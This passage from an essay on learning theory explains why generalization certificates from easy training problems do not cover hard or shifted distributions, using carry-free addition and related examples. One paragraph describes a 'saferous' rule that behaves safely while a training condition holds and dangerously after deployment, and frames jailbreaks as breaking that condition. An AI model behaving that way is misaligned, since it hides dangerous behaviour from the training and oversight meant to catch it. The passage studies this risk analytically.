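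The posterior that makes the bound as low as possible is the *Gibbs posterior*, which multiplies each rule's prior probability by $e^{-\lambda \times \text{training error}}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. It resembles a Bayesian posterior, except that $\lambda$ sets how strongly training errors count against a rule. Rules with the same training error keep the relative probabilities that the prior gave them, however many training examples there are.

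### The divergence compares rules, not problems

$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ compares two distributions over rules, and the hard distribution does not appear in the formula, so it does not measure how far the learner has to extrapolate. The KL divergence between the hard and easy distributions is a separate quantity, which compares distributions over instances. In the addition task, this second divergence is infinite because the hard distribution produces only pairs that the easy one never does. $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is about 42 for the posterior spread over a billion tables, regardless of which problems we intend to use that posterior on.

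Only the concentration step connects error to data. Like its counterpart in the Occam proof, it fails on the hard distribution, where columnwise addition would have a gap of 1 on every sample. With $\lambda = 1{,}922$ and 10,000 examples, the left side of the exponential inequality would be $e^{1922}$, but the proof works only if it is at most about $e^{46}$. Change of measure and Markov's inequality would still hold, but they would give an error limit above 100%.

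Ebtekar and colleagues observe that the divergence between the prior and the posterior does not change if one transforms both in the same reversible way. This invariance shows how little the bound constrains performance on hard problems. If we add 1 to every rule's answers on hard instances and leave its easy answers alone, the divergence and the training error stay the same, so the bound does too. But a posterior concentrated on ordinary addition, which is right on every hard instance, becomes one concentrated on a rule that is wrong on all of them. The theorem accepts any prior fixed in advance, including the transformed one, even if it looks contrived. Bounds for a separate target distribution do exist. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2017) proves one that includes a separate term measuring the distance between the training and target distributions.

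### From vacuous bounds to compressed networks

A natural choice for a network is to let both distributions be Gaussian. The prior draws every weight around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the posterior draws each one around its trained value with standard deviation $s$. For a network with $N$ weights whose trained values form the vector $\mu$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{N}{2}\left[\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2} - 1\right].$$

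The second term is smaller when the network tolerates more noise. With a million weights and $s$ at a tenth of $\sigma$, the term is about 1.8 million, so the bound is vacuous for fewer than 900,000 examples. If the network still worked with $s$ at nine tenths of $\sigma$, the term would be about 10,400. Real networks usually tolerate a lot of noise in some directions and very little in others.

Measures such as the VC dimension typically give vacuous bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples, as *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) recounts. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for such networks by searching for a noisy posterior with a low bound. Other researchers returned to a posterior on one rule and compressed the network until its description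 was short enough to give a non-vacuous bound. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues tightened these compression bounds in 2022 and extended them to language models in 2024, certifying how well a model predicts the next token (piece of text). Later work rounded each weight to 4 bits. *Requential Coding* (2026) introduced a shorter code and applied it to models of various sizes, each trained for one pass over 2 billion tokens. The bounds improved along with measured performance as the models grew. Even an idealized version of the rounding method was competitive only for small models trained for unusually long.

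### A certificate for a model trained on mathematics

Predicting text is a different task from solving problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model writes answers, a program checks them, and an update to the weights makes answers that pass more likely. The model was Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight language model with 4 billion weights. The mathematics training set had 456,285 questions, from high-school exercises to International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

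At 16 bits per weight, a description of the whole model would take 64 billion bits, and the penalty for this sample of 456,285 prompts would be around 22,000 percentage points. But the pre-trained model existed before the sample was drawn, so it can be part of the code that turns descriptions into rules. The description then only has to cover the change that the new training makes to the weights. That change must still have a short description, because the penalty reaches 100 percentage points at about a million bits.

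The usual way to train a small update is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds to each large matrix of weights the product of two thin matrices and trains only those. Even the smallest version of this gave vacuous bounds for the 4-billion-weight model. Zhu and colleagues therefore used a more restricted form called TinyLoRA. It splits a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ into approximate factors $U\Sigma V^{\top}$ and allows only updates of the form

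$$\Delta W = U\,\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{16} v_i P_i\right)V^{\top},$$

where the $P_i$ are random matrices generated from a fixed seed. (They have nothing to do with the prior.) Training adjusts only the 16 numbers $v_i$. There are 249 such places in the model, so the whole update consists of 3,984 numbers.

Reinforcement learning can adjust these few numbers directly, but the researchers got better results by first training a *teacher*, the same model with a much larger update, and then training the TinyLoRA *student* to imitate it. The theorem allows this because it places no restriction on how the learner finds its rule. The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provided a training signal for every token, which is far more informative than one reward per answer. In mathematics, this earned about 10% more reward during training than direct reinforcement learning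 did in the same number of steps. Skipping the teacher lowered the bounds by 15% on average.

Finally, they rounded each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five values. Recording which value each number takes requires 7,642 bits with a standard compression code. Storing the five values takes another 80 bits, and identifying which of ten rounding schemes was used takes 4, for a total of 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte. Across the four domains in the paper, the students' updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teachers', and the students kept 84–97% of the accuracy of standard LoRA training.

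### How large the penalty is

A rule, as defined so far, always gives the same answer to the same instance, but a language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Zhu and colleagues handle this with the *Gumbel-max trick*. Before each token, they add independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the model's score for every possible token, then pick the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. The noise distribution doesn't depend on the model, so the noise can be treated as part of the instance, and the model becomes an ordinary rule that maps a question and its noise to an answer.

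Checking 64 answers to every training question would require some 29 million answers. The researchers instead drew 4,096 of the questions at random and generated 64 answers to each. With $m$ training questions, $m_0$ of them in this subsample, $n$ answers per question and a description of $L$ bits, the bound says that with probability at least $1-d$,

$$\text{accuracy} \ge \text{measured accuracy} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/d)}{2m_0}} - \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + 2\ln L + \ln(3/d)}{2m}}.$$

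This is the Hoeffding version of the Occam bound, applied to the questions and again to the noise, with an extra term for the subsample. Splitting the failure probability equally among these three sources of randomness gives the 3. The $2 \ln L$ term accounts for turning the compressed file into a prefix code.

For mathematics, $d$ is 0.05, so $\ln(3/d)$ is 4.1. The subsample term is $\sqrt{4.1/8{,}192}$, or 2.2 percentage points. It does not depend on the description length, because the student was already fixed when the subsample was drawn. The 7,726 bits contribute 5,355 under the other square root, and the remaining two terms add 22 in total. Dividing the sum by $2 \times 456{,}285$ and taking the root gives a penalty of 7.7 points for the limited number of training questions. The use of 64 answers per question adds an eighth of that, about 1.0, which brings the second term to 8.6 points.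 The total penalty is 10.9 points. If the student answered 60% of the sampled questions correctly, its certified accuracy would be at least 49.1%.

The same calculation for the other domains, with the description lengths and sample sizes from the paper, gives smaller penalties:

| Domain | Description length (bits) | Training prompts | Penalty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7,726 | 456,285 | 10.9 |
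| Programming | 3,426 | 504,885 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 3,710 | 438,908 | 8.3 |
| Database queries (Text-to-SQL) | 7,987 | 2,544,390 | 6.0 |

In programming and general knowledge, over 80% of the numbers in the update rounded to the same value close to zero, so the lists compressed well. The database task has the longest description but the lowest penalty, because its training set is more than five times as large as the others.

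These figures agree with the gap of 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues report between the students' measured accuracy and their certificates. In all four domains, the certificate exceeded the original model's accuracy by 9 to 51 points. So unless the sample was unlucky, the training must have taught the students something that carries over to new questions from the same source.

An appendix also gives a bound for the reward used to train on database queries, which runs from −1 for a malformed query to 1 for a correct one. The reported bound is 0.56, compared with a measured reward of 0.64 for the student and 0.04 for the original model. Every term of the penalty grows with the range of the reward, which is 2 here, so by the formula the penalty should be about 0.12 and the bound about 0.52. The improvement is very large with either bound, but part of it may come from learning the required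 format, since the grader gives no credit for a good query outside the prescribed tags.

### What compression adds to an ordinary test

This is a weaker guarantee of accuracy than a simple test would give. Each stage of training ran for 200 steps with 64 questions per step, so the teacher and student together saw at most 25,600 of the 456,285 mathematics questions. The rest could have served as test questions. If a model answers 4,096 unseen questions 64 times each, applying Hoeffding's inequality twice gives a penalty of 2.4 points, whatever the description length.

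Lamb and colleagues give two reasons for using compression bounds anyway. First, labelled data may be too scarce to set any aside, though that was hardly the case here. Second, a test certificate depends only on the test score and the number of test questions, so it cannot be used to identify which properties of a trained model go along with good generalization. In their experiments, they adapted five existing *judges*, models that decide whether another model's response is safe, to four collections of labelled examples. Their most compact update to a judge with 8 billion weights used one 2-bit number for each of 32 layers, plus 16 bits for a common scale, or 80 bits in total. By the square-root formula, a description of that size loosens the bound by about 20 points with the 792 examples of the smallest collection and about 1 point with the 300,567 of the largest.

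On the largest collection, the compact updates had certified error rates between 17% and 23%, while the bounds for standard LoRA were vacuous. But the compact judges erred more often on test data than the standard LoRA judges, by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. Ranking two models by their certificates can therefore put them in the wrong order, even on the distribution the certificates cover. The strength of the certificates depended much more on the size of the update than on the size of the underlying model.

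These bounds require the pre-trained model to be independent of the sample, because it is part of the prior. That is hard to check for a model trained on much of the public internet. The mathematics questions used by Zhu and colleagues come from a collection published in 2024, and Qwen3.5 was released in February 2026, so its pre-training data may include some of them. If it does, the proof does not strictly apply, because the prior, like the code in an Occam bound, must be chosen without looking at the sample.

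### Where the certificate stops

Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds apply only if the model meets the same distribution in use as in training. The bounds fail under a change of domain unless labelled data from the new domain are available, in which case the same paper proves a separate bound. Lamb and colleagues set the same limit. A judge's certificate no longer holds if someone changes the model the judge monitors, that model's standing instructions, its settings for generating text, or the mix of prompts that users send.

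The mathematics certificate covers only average accuracy over the mixture of high-school and Olympiad questions, so the student could do much worse on the Olympiad questions than on the rest. If we applied the certificate to problems harder than any in the collection, the 7,726 bits, the 456,285 questions and the 10.9-point penalty would all stay the same. But we would be subtracting the penalty from accuracy measured on the easier problems in the collection, which gives no guarantee for the harder ones.

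## A short rule that is perfect on easy problems and wrong on every hard one

Suppose a learner has 10,000 carry-free problems with correct answers and returns the shortest rule that fits them all. With the made-up lengths above, that rule is columnwise addition without carrying. Its certified error bound of 0.46% is correct for carry-free problems, but the rule gets every problem with a carry wrong.

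### Dropping the carry

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) describe long addition as a short procedure: align the two numbers, add up the columns from right to left, and carry a one into the next column whenever a sum exceeds 9. Columnwise addition is the same procedure without the carrying. Its program is shorter in a language that has neither rule built in, because it doesn't have to store anything from the previous column. In *Carryless Arithmetic Mod 10*, Applegate, LeBrun and Sloane (2010) worked out the number theory of imaginary islanders who add this way. For 785 + 376, the columns sum to 11, 15 and 10 from right to left, so the islanders write 051, or 51, instead of the ordinary answer, 1161.

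Columnwise and ordinary addition agree exactly when an instance has no carry. If there is a carry, the leftmost column whose digits sum to ten or more sends a one into the column on its left, whose own digits sum to nine or less. Columnwise addition writes that sum unchanged, while ordinary addition writes a different digit (one more, or 0 in place of 9). If there is no column on the left, the ordinary answer has a sixth digit that the columnwise answer lacks.

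| | Columnwise addition | Ordinary addition |
|---|---|---|
| Description length (bits) | 60 | 90 |
| Certificate for the easy distribution | 0.46% | 0.67% |
| Error on the easy distribution | 0% | 0% |
| Error on random five-digit pairs | 95% | 0% |
| Error on the hard distribution | 100% | 0% |

The 95% is $1 - 0.55^5$, the share of all five-digit pairs that produce at least one carry. Both certificates are true, but neither measures how well a rule handles carries. Anyone who used the lower certificate to choose the better adder would pick the wrong rule.

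Using a distribution over many rules doesn't help either. The PAC-Bayes posterior described earlier covers a billion rules, each with its own table of digits to write when a column reaches ten. None of them passes a one to the left, so by the argument about the leftmost carrying column, they are all wrong on every hard instance. Catoni's bound still gives this posterior a certificate of 4.8%.

Columnwise addition is a natural operation. Applegate and colleagues show that it amounts to adding polynomials whose coefficients wrap around at ten, so it obeys the usual laws of addition, and subtraction always works without negative numbers. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, analyzed a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, after training it to add five-digit numbers. Separate parts of the network added each column modulo 10 and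 handled the carry, and during training the column sums improved faster than the carrying. The training data included many carries, so we can't infer from this experiment what a network trained only on carry-free sums would do. But it does show that a network can represent columnwise addition and learns it readily.

### If easy, use one rule, else another

Nothing in the example depends on carries. Take any rule $h$ that does well on easy instances, any rule $g$ whatever, and a test $E$ that recognizes easy instances. Combine them into

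$$h'(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } x \text{ passes } E,\\ g(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On easy instances $h'$ and $h$ are the same function, so they have the same training error on every possible sample. To write $h'$ down, use a few bits, say $c$, to announce an "if, else" rule, followed by the codewords for the test and the two rules. In a prefix code, the decoder can tell where each codeword ends. The length is therefore

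$$L(h') = L(h) + L(g) + L(E) + c,$$

and for a rule without training errors the certificate rises by $(L(g) + L(E) + c)\ln 2 / m$.

For example, let $h$ be ordinary addition and let $g$ answer 0 to everything. If the test, the zero rule and the announcement take 40 bits together, the combined rule takes 130 bits and has a certificate of 0.95% from 10,000 examples, compared with 0.67% for ordinary addition alone. With a million examples, the extra 40 bits add less than 0.003 percentage points to the certificate. The same construction can repair columnwise addition if $g$ is ordinary addition. A low certificate is therefore compatible with any error on hard problems from 0 to 100%, as long as some short $g$ has that error.

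Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same construction to AI safety. Let $E$ be some condition that holds throughout training and fails once people use the system, and call a response "saferous" if it is safe while $E$ holds and dangerous otherwise. Because $E$ holds throughout training, training on safe responses is also training on saferous ones. They add that most jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training) can be seen as ways of making such a condition fail.

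A rule can also go wrong outside the sample without any visible "if". Another example from Ebtekar and colleagues uses arithmetic modulo 19, in which one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 19. The functions

$$f_1(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

agree at 4, 8 and 11, and at none of the other 16 inputs. The first is one of the 361 functions of the form $a_1x + a_0$. The second is one of the 361 functions of the form $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$. If one had fixed either set in advance with equal weights, its members would have the same certificates as those of the other. The second set may well feel tailored to the three observations, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that without our intuitive preference for the first, the situation is formally symmetric. One can of course reply that patched or contrived rules are improbable, but that is a belief about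 the world which the bounds neither need nor supply.

### Two possible true rules and the same easy data

So far the true rule has been ordinary addition, and the learner failed because it preferred another rule. A better learner might avoid that mistake. But if the true rule is itself uncertain, there is a limit to how well any learner can do.

Suppose the true rule is either $f_1$ or $f_2$, which agree on every instance in the easy support and differ on every instance in the hard one. However many labelled easy instances the learner receives, its expected error on the hard distribution is at least one half for at least one of the two rules.

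The proof is short. Easy instances have the same labels under $f_1$ and $f_2$, so the learner sees the same data in both cases and returns the same rule $h$. (If it makes random choices, give it the same coin flips in both cases.) On a hard instance $x$, the answer $h(x)$ can't equal both $f_1(x)$ and $f_2(x)$, so it is wrong in at least one case. Averaging over the hard distribution gives

$$\Pr_{x \sim D_{\text{hard}}}[h(x) \neq f_1(x)] + \Pr_{x \sim D_{\text{hard}}}[h(x) \neq f_2(x)] \ge 1.$$

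This holds for every sample and every sequence of coin flips, so it also holds on average over them, and two numbers that sum to at least 1 can't both be below one half.

This limit holds for any sample size and any amount of computation, even if the learner knows both distributions exactly and knows that the truth is either $f_1$ or $f_2$. Such a learner can attain the limit by tossing a coin and returning one of the two, which makes its expected hard error one half in either case. Unlabelled hard instances don't help, since they look the same under both rules.

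In the addition task, $f_1$ could be ordinary addition and $f_2$ columnwise addition. One of the imaginary islanders and a schoolteacher would mark a worksheet of carry-free sums identically. On hard problems, the learner that returns the shortest rule would always be right by the islanders' standard and wrong by everyone else's, while a learner that always returns ordinary addition would do the reverse.

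The limit gets worse when there are more possible true rules. Let $f_c$ agree with ordinary addition on easy instances and add $c$ to the correct sum on hard ones, for $c$ from 0 to 9. An answer to a hard instance can match at most one of these ten rules, so for at least one of them the expected error on hard instances is 90% or more.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves a version of the two-rule limit in which only a fraction of the instances in use lie outside the training support. If that fraction is $q$, the calculation above gives a limit of $q/2$. For random five-digit pairs, $q$ is about 95%, so the limit is about 47.5%. (Related impossibility theorems exist for domain adaptation, the study of learning on one distribution for use on another.) Zhao concludes that no algorithm is robust to arbitrary distribution shifts, and that theory can only help us state, test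 and use assumptions about a particular shift. Here, such an assumption would have to rule out one of the two true rules, or at least limit how much they differ on hard instances.

### "For every distribution"

Textbooks call bounds like Occam's distribution-free. In lecture notes on learning theory, Sutherland (2025) calls it striking that such bounds don't depend on anything about the distribution. A bound obtained from a sample of easy problems doesn't carry over to hard ones, though the term "distribution-free" can wrongly suggest that it does.

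It does hold for the hard one, provided the training sample also comes from there. Write $e(h)$ for the certificate of a rule $h$. The theorem says that for every distribution $D$,

$$\Pr_{S \sim D^m}\big[\text{every } h \text{ that fits } S \text{ has } \mathrm{err}_D(h) \le e(h)\big] \ge 1 - d,$$

where $S \sim D^m$ means that the sample consists of $m$ independent draws from $D$. The letter $D$ appears twice, once for the source of the sample and once for the error. We may put any distribution in its place, but it has to be the same one in both. Extrapolation would need a statement with two separate quantifiers, for every $D$ and every $D'$:

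$$\Pr_{S \sim D^m}\big[\text{every } h \text{ that fits } S \text{ has } \mathrm{err}_{D'}(h) \le e(h)\big] \ge 1 - d.$$

Columnwise addition is a counterexample to this second statement. When $D$ is the easy distribution and $D'$ the hard one, it fits every sample from $D$, but its error on $D'$ is 1, above the certified bound of 0.0046.

The theorem's guarantee also holds if $D$ is uniform over all five-digit pairs. Columnwise addition then fits a random training problem with probability 5%, and fits ten of them with probability about one in ten trillion. So a learner given ten or more such problems would practically never return it. The bound protects against columnwise addition whenever the sample comes from a distribution on which that rule often errs.

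### More easy problems

More data from the easy distribution cannot distinguish the two rules, because it eliminates only rules that err somewhere on that distribution. A million carry-free problems would lower the certificate for columnwise addition from 0.46% to less than 0.005%, and both rules would fit even a complete list of all 503 million easy problems with their answers.

More data also reduce the advantage that short rules have in the bound. The certificates of a 60-bit and a 90-bit rule differ by $30 \ln 2/m$, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size $m$. This would happen even if the short rule were the one that is right on hard problems.

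In practice, a bigger collection may include some hard problems by accident. That would help, but hard problems would then be rare in training rather than absent, which is a separate case.

### A tighter bound

The 0.46% certificate is loose, since columnwise addition has zero error on the easy distribution. Much of the research on generalization bounds has gone into closing such gaps. But closing this one would only lower the certificate to 0%, and the rule would still be wrong on every hard problem.

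Suppose a different formula, using the same sample and the same trained rule, limits the hard error directly. Whichever of $f_1$ and $f_2$ is true, the formula's output is at least the trained rule's hard error with probability at least $1-d$. Since the samples and the trained rule are the same in both cases, the union bound implies that the output is at least as large as both hard errors with probability at least $1-2d$. The two errors sum to at least 1, so the larger is at least 50%, and the output must be too. At $d = 1\%$, this happens for at least 98% of samples. The formula may use the description length, the network's weights, the margin by which it prefers its answers, or anything else about the trained rule, because none of this differs between the two cases.

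### A test on fresh easy problems

Practitioners trust held-out tests more than bounds, and they are right to do so when estimating error on the easy distribution. Columnwise addition passes every such test. The certificate of 0.046% calculated earlier for 10,000 fresh problems is valid here too, but it doesn't cover problems that require carrying. The 2022 paper *Predicting is not Understanding* explains more generally that training and validation measure performance inside one domain, so they don't establish performance elsewhere.

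*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 270 small transformers trained to accept or reject strings of opening and closing brackets. None of the million training strings had equal numbers of each bracket but improper nesting, so a model could classify them all correctly by either counting brackets or checking the nesting. The researchers varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads (the parts that move information between positions), the penalty on large weights, the random starting weights and the order of the data. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind.

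Li and colleagues then tested the models on strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but bad nesting. One group of models accepted nearly all of these, as the counting rule would. Another group mostly rejected them, as the nesting rule would. A third, smaller group went by the first symbol alone. If those models had also used this shortcut on the ordinary strings, they would have got only about 75% right. So they had an "if easy, else" rule that nobody designed, with a good rule for familiar strings and a bad one for the rest. Li and colleagues suspect that the bad rule is left over from early in training and that the finished network suppresses it only on familiar input.

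A model's attention patterns on ordinary strings often predicted which rule it would follow. These patterns give information about the model that a held-out score cannot, but that information is useful only to someone who already knows whether counting or nesting is correct.

The same thing happens with addition. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of networks on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many network sizes, runs that differed only in random seed split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. One-layer networks all failed on the longer sums despite perfect accuracy at the training lengths. The Neural GPU, a network designed to learn algorithms, did well on random sums but failed when a carry had to run through many columns (*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*,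 2016). In decimal addition, most trained models became unreliable when the carry ran through more than six columns. Each additional column makes such a carry about ten times rarer, so a test on random sums would hardly ever reveal the problem.

These are small networks on artificial tasks, but *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found the same problem in practical systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction. In each field, the same training procedure could produce models with equally strong held-out scores that behaved very differently in use.

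A model need not fail on problems its test set leaves out. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained small transformers to add two, three or four numbers below 1,000, then tested them on sums with the largest possible carry in every column. The models remained generally accurate, though less so with more numbers to add. This decline may be partly because such sums are rarer in training when there are more numbers. By a rough count, about 13% of random sums of two numbers carry in every column, while only about one in 9,000 random sums of four numbers has the maximum carry of 3 in every column. However, all these sums were in the training support, unlike carries in the running example.

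### A photograph with a yellow corner

The shorter rule is wrong in the addition example, whereas the longer rule is wrong in Aaronson and colleagues' cat-and-dog classifier, which otherwise has the same structure. Let $x$ be 0 if a photograph shows a cat and 1 if it shows a dog, and let $y$ be 0 if its top-left pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. The intended rule outputs $x$. The rival outputs $x \oplus y$, where $\oplus$ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of $x$ and $y$ is 1.

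In every training photograph $y = 0$, and $x \oplus 0 = x$, so the two rules agree. If $y = 1$ in every photograph after training, then $x \oplus 1 = 1 - x$, and the rival calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat, even if the proportions of cats and dogs stay the same. Because there are only two possible answers, any rule's error rates under the two possible truths sum to 1 on the yellow-cornered photographs, so lowering the error rate under one truth raises it by the same amount under the other.

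The rival is an "if easy, else" rule whose test looks at one pixel. Specifying one of a million pixels takes 20 bits, which raises the error bound from 10,000 photographs by about 0.14 percentage points. The swap adds a little more. Aaronson and colleagues note that a neural network can represent the two rules almost equally easily, so the bounds cannot explain why a real network would ignore the pixel, as everyone expects.

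Whether the intended rule is shorter than its rival depends on which features are treated as basic. Aaronson and colleagues trace this problem to a puzzle the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946 about "grue", a colour word that means green until some future date and blue afterwards. Someone who took $z = x \oplus y$ as the basic feature of a photograph would write the rival as $z$ and the intended rule as $z \oplus y$, and would find the rival shorter. Even when both distributions, the sample and the set of candidate rules are fixed, success on the yellow corner depends on which rule the learning algorithm favours by default.

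## Does it help to believe that the world is simple?

A rule that changes its behaviour on hard problems usually takes more bits to write down than one that doesn't. In the cat-and-dog example, swapping the answers whenever one pixel is yellow adds about 20 bits. If every extra bit halves the probability that a rule is true, the rule with the swap is about a million times less probable than the plain classifier. This argument treats the prior as the probability that a rule is true, which no generalization bound does. It is still a natural reply to rules with a built-in switch, and most people would accept its conclusion about the photograph.

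### A prior as bookkeeping and as belief

In a bound, the prior only divides up the failure probability, which the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls a "confidence budget". *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) describes the prior as "an analytical device", which the learning algorithm need not use.

A bound can be valid even if nobody could sensibly believe its prior. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) shows that the tightest bounds sometimes require using part of the data to choose the prior and the rest to compute the bound. Suppose someone trains on 1,000 of the 10,000 carry-free problems, obtains columnwise addition, and puts the whole prior on that rule. The rule also fits the other 9,000 problems, so it gets a valid certificate of $\ln(100)/9{,}000$, or 0.05%. As a belief, the same prior would mean complete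 certainty that columnwise addition is the true rule, and no evidence could change it.

In Bayesian inference, the prior $P(h)$ is the probability that $h$ is the true rule. If the labels are reliable, a rule that gets any training instance wrong drops out, and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The probability that the right answer to an instance $x$ is $y$ is then the share of the surviving weight that belongs to rules answering $y$:

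$$\Pr[f(x) = y \mid S] = \frac{\sum_{h \text{ fits } S,\; h(x) = y} P(h)}{\sum_{h \text{ fits } S} P(h)}.$$

This formula does not require $x$ to come from the easy distribution, so it gives probabilities for hard instances too. According to Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), PAC learning needs an assumption about the distribution of the observations but only a qualitative decision about which rules to consider, whereas a Bayesian can do without the distributional assumption but has to say how probable each rule is.

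### A billion to one, for and against

If two rules both fit the sample, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities where the prior put them. With the weights $2^{-L(h)}$, this gives

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid S)}{P(h_2 \mid S)} = \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)} = 2^{\,L(h_2) - L(h_1)}.$$

Let $h_1$ be ordinary addition, which takes 90 bits to describe, and let $h_2$ be a rule that needs 30 more bits and adds correctly until a carry occurs, then does something else. Under the belief that the world is simple, the odds are $2^{30}$, or about a billion, to one in favour of ordinary addition. If the true rule is the shortest one that fits the data, the belief is correct, and the learner can answer hard problems that no bound covers.

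Odds of a billion to one against each such switch are not odds of a billion to one against there being a switch, because there are very many possible switches. Take all the "if easy, use $h$, else use $g$" rules built on the same $h$, where $E$ is again the test for easy instances and $c$ the cost in bits of announcing the switch. Applying Kraft's inequality to $g$ and again to $E$ gives

$$\sum_{g,\,E} 2^{-(L(h) + L(g) + L(E) + c)} \le 2^{-L(h)} \cdot 2^{-c}.$$

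If the announcement takes 3 bits, this guarantees odds of only 8 to 1 for the plain rule against all its switched versions together. The real odds should be better, since most tests $E$ would not pass every easy instance, and many switches would change few answers. Still, a simple extrapolation deserves much less confidence than a comparison with one contrived rival suggests.

Columnwise addition takes 60 bits. Comparing it with ordinary addition by the same formula gives $2^{30}$ again, but the odds of about a billion to one now favor the wrong rule. If these two rules were the only candidates, the learner would answer 52 to the problem 00027 + 00035 and assign the correct answer, 62, a probability of about one in a billion. To someone who believes in columnwise addition, ordinary addition has the suspicious switch, since it behaves normally on every problem so far and then changes the digit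 to the left when a column reaches ten.

A poor prior therefore loosens the bound, which still holds for easy problems, but in Bayesian inference it can produce extreme confidence in false answers to hard problems.

### What one has to assume

Suppose the learner has seen every easy instance with its label. The surviving rules form a set $F$, which contains every rule that is right on all easy instances. If the learner draws a rule from its posterior $Q$, its expected error on the hard distribution is

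$$\mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{hard}}}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{hard}}}\left[\frac{P(\{h \in F : h(x) \neq f(x)\})}{P(F)}\right].$$

This error is low exactly when, on a typical hard instance, rules that agree with the true one hold most of the prior weight in $F$. The true rule therefore has to be typical of the prior, in the sense that its answers to hard problems are the ones that short rules in $F$ mostly give. It need not be the shortest rule in $F$. If the true rule had been drawn at random from the prior, the probabilities would be right on average, and answers with a probability of 99% would be correct 99% of the time, but nobody drew the rule for addition this way.

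Easy data cannot test this assumption. A common way to compare two priors is by their *marginal likelihood*, the probability each assigns to the observed labels. Here that is the total weight of the rules that fit the labels. Suppose we start with the prior that gives columnwise addition 60 bits and ordinary addition 90, and swap the two weights. Both rules fit every easy sample, so the swap leaves the marginal likelihood unchanged however much easy data we collect, even though one prior gives the right rule about a billion times the weight of the wrong one and the other does the reverse.

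Whether the labels on the easy distribution follow a simple pattern can be checked against the training data. If they followed none, no short rule would fit 10,000 of them, except by a very unlikely accident. On the hard distribution, the lack of a simple pattern would go undetected until someone labels a hard problem.

Anyone who assumes that the world is simple must also specify a language in which to measure length. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves that for any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, one can choose a universal description language that ranks the hypotheses by length in any order. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of a program that prints zeros forever, which is shorter in Python than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, but longer on a "gruesome" machine with other basic operations.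 Lengths in two universal languages differ by at most a constant, but a constant of 31 bits is enough to overturn odds of a billion to one. Joe Carlsmith, in the report *Scheming AIs*, uses "simplicity realism" for the view that simplicity is objective, whatever the language, and prefers not to assume it. He also warns against using "simple" to mean only "probable at the outset", since simple hypotheses are then more probable by definition. So the belief that the world is simple is definite only if it means that the true rule is typical of the prior defined by a particular language.

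### No Free Lunch

*No Free Lunch* theorems show that a learner who avoids assuming the world is simple by treating all rules alike learns nothing about unseen instances. Ebtekar and colleagues give a version that needs only counting. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs and $k$ possible answers, and the learner has seen the correct answers to $m$ inputs. Each of the other $n - m$ inputs could still have any answer, so $k^{\,n-m}$ functions fit the data. For any one unseen input, exactly $k^{\,n-m-1}$ of these functions give each possible answer. A learner who starts with equal weights on all functions therefore still gives every answer for that input a probability of $1/k$.

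Suppose a learner working in arithmetic modulo 19 has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and about 15 quintillion of them give each of the 19 possible answers. The function $f_1(x) = x$ gives 0, while the cubic $f_2$, which also fits, gives 9. Preferring low-degree polynomials would select $f_1$, but this preference does not work in general. The function that rounds its input down to a multiple of ten is easy to describe, yet low-degree polynomials fit it very badly.

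For the addition task, suppose an answer can be any whole number from 0 to 199,998. After training on all 503 million easy problems, a learner with equal weights would give the correct answer to 27 + 35 a probability of one in 199,999. It would do just as badly on an easy problem missing from its training data.

This does not contradict the Occam bound, which holds for every true rule. The bound guarantees only that a short rule that fits the sample will do well on the easy distribution, and for most possible true rules, no short rule fits. Ebtekar and colleagues write that theory can guarantee either that a learner will not *overfit* (do much worse on new examples than in training) or that it will not *underfit* (do badly even in training), but it cannot guarantee both without an assumption about the problem.

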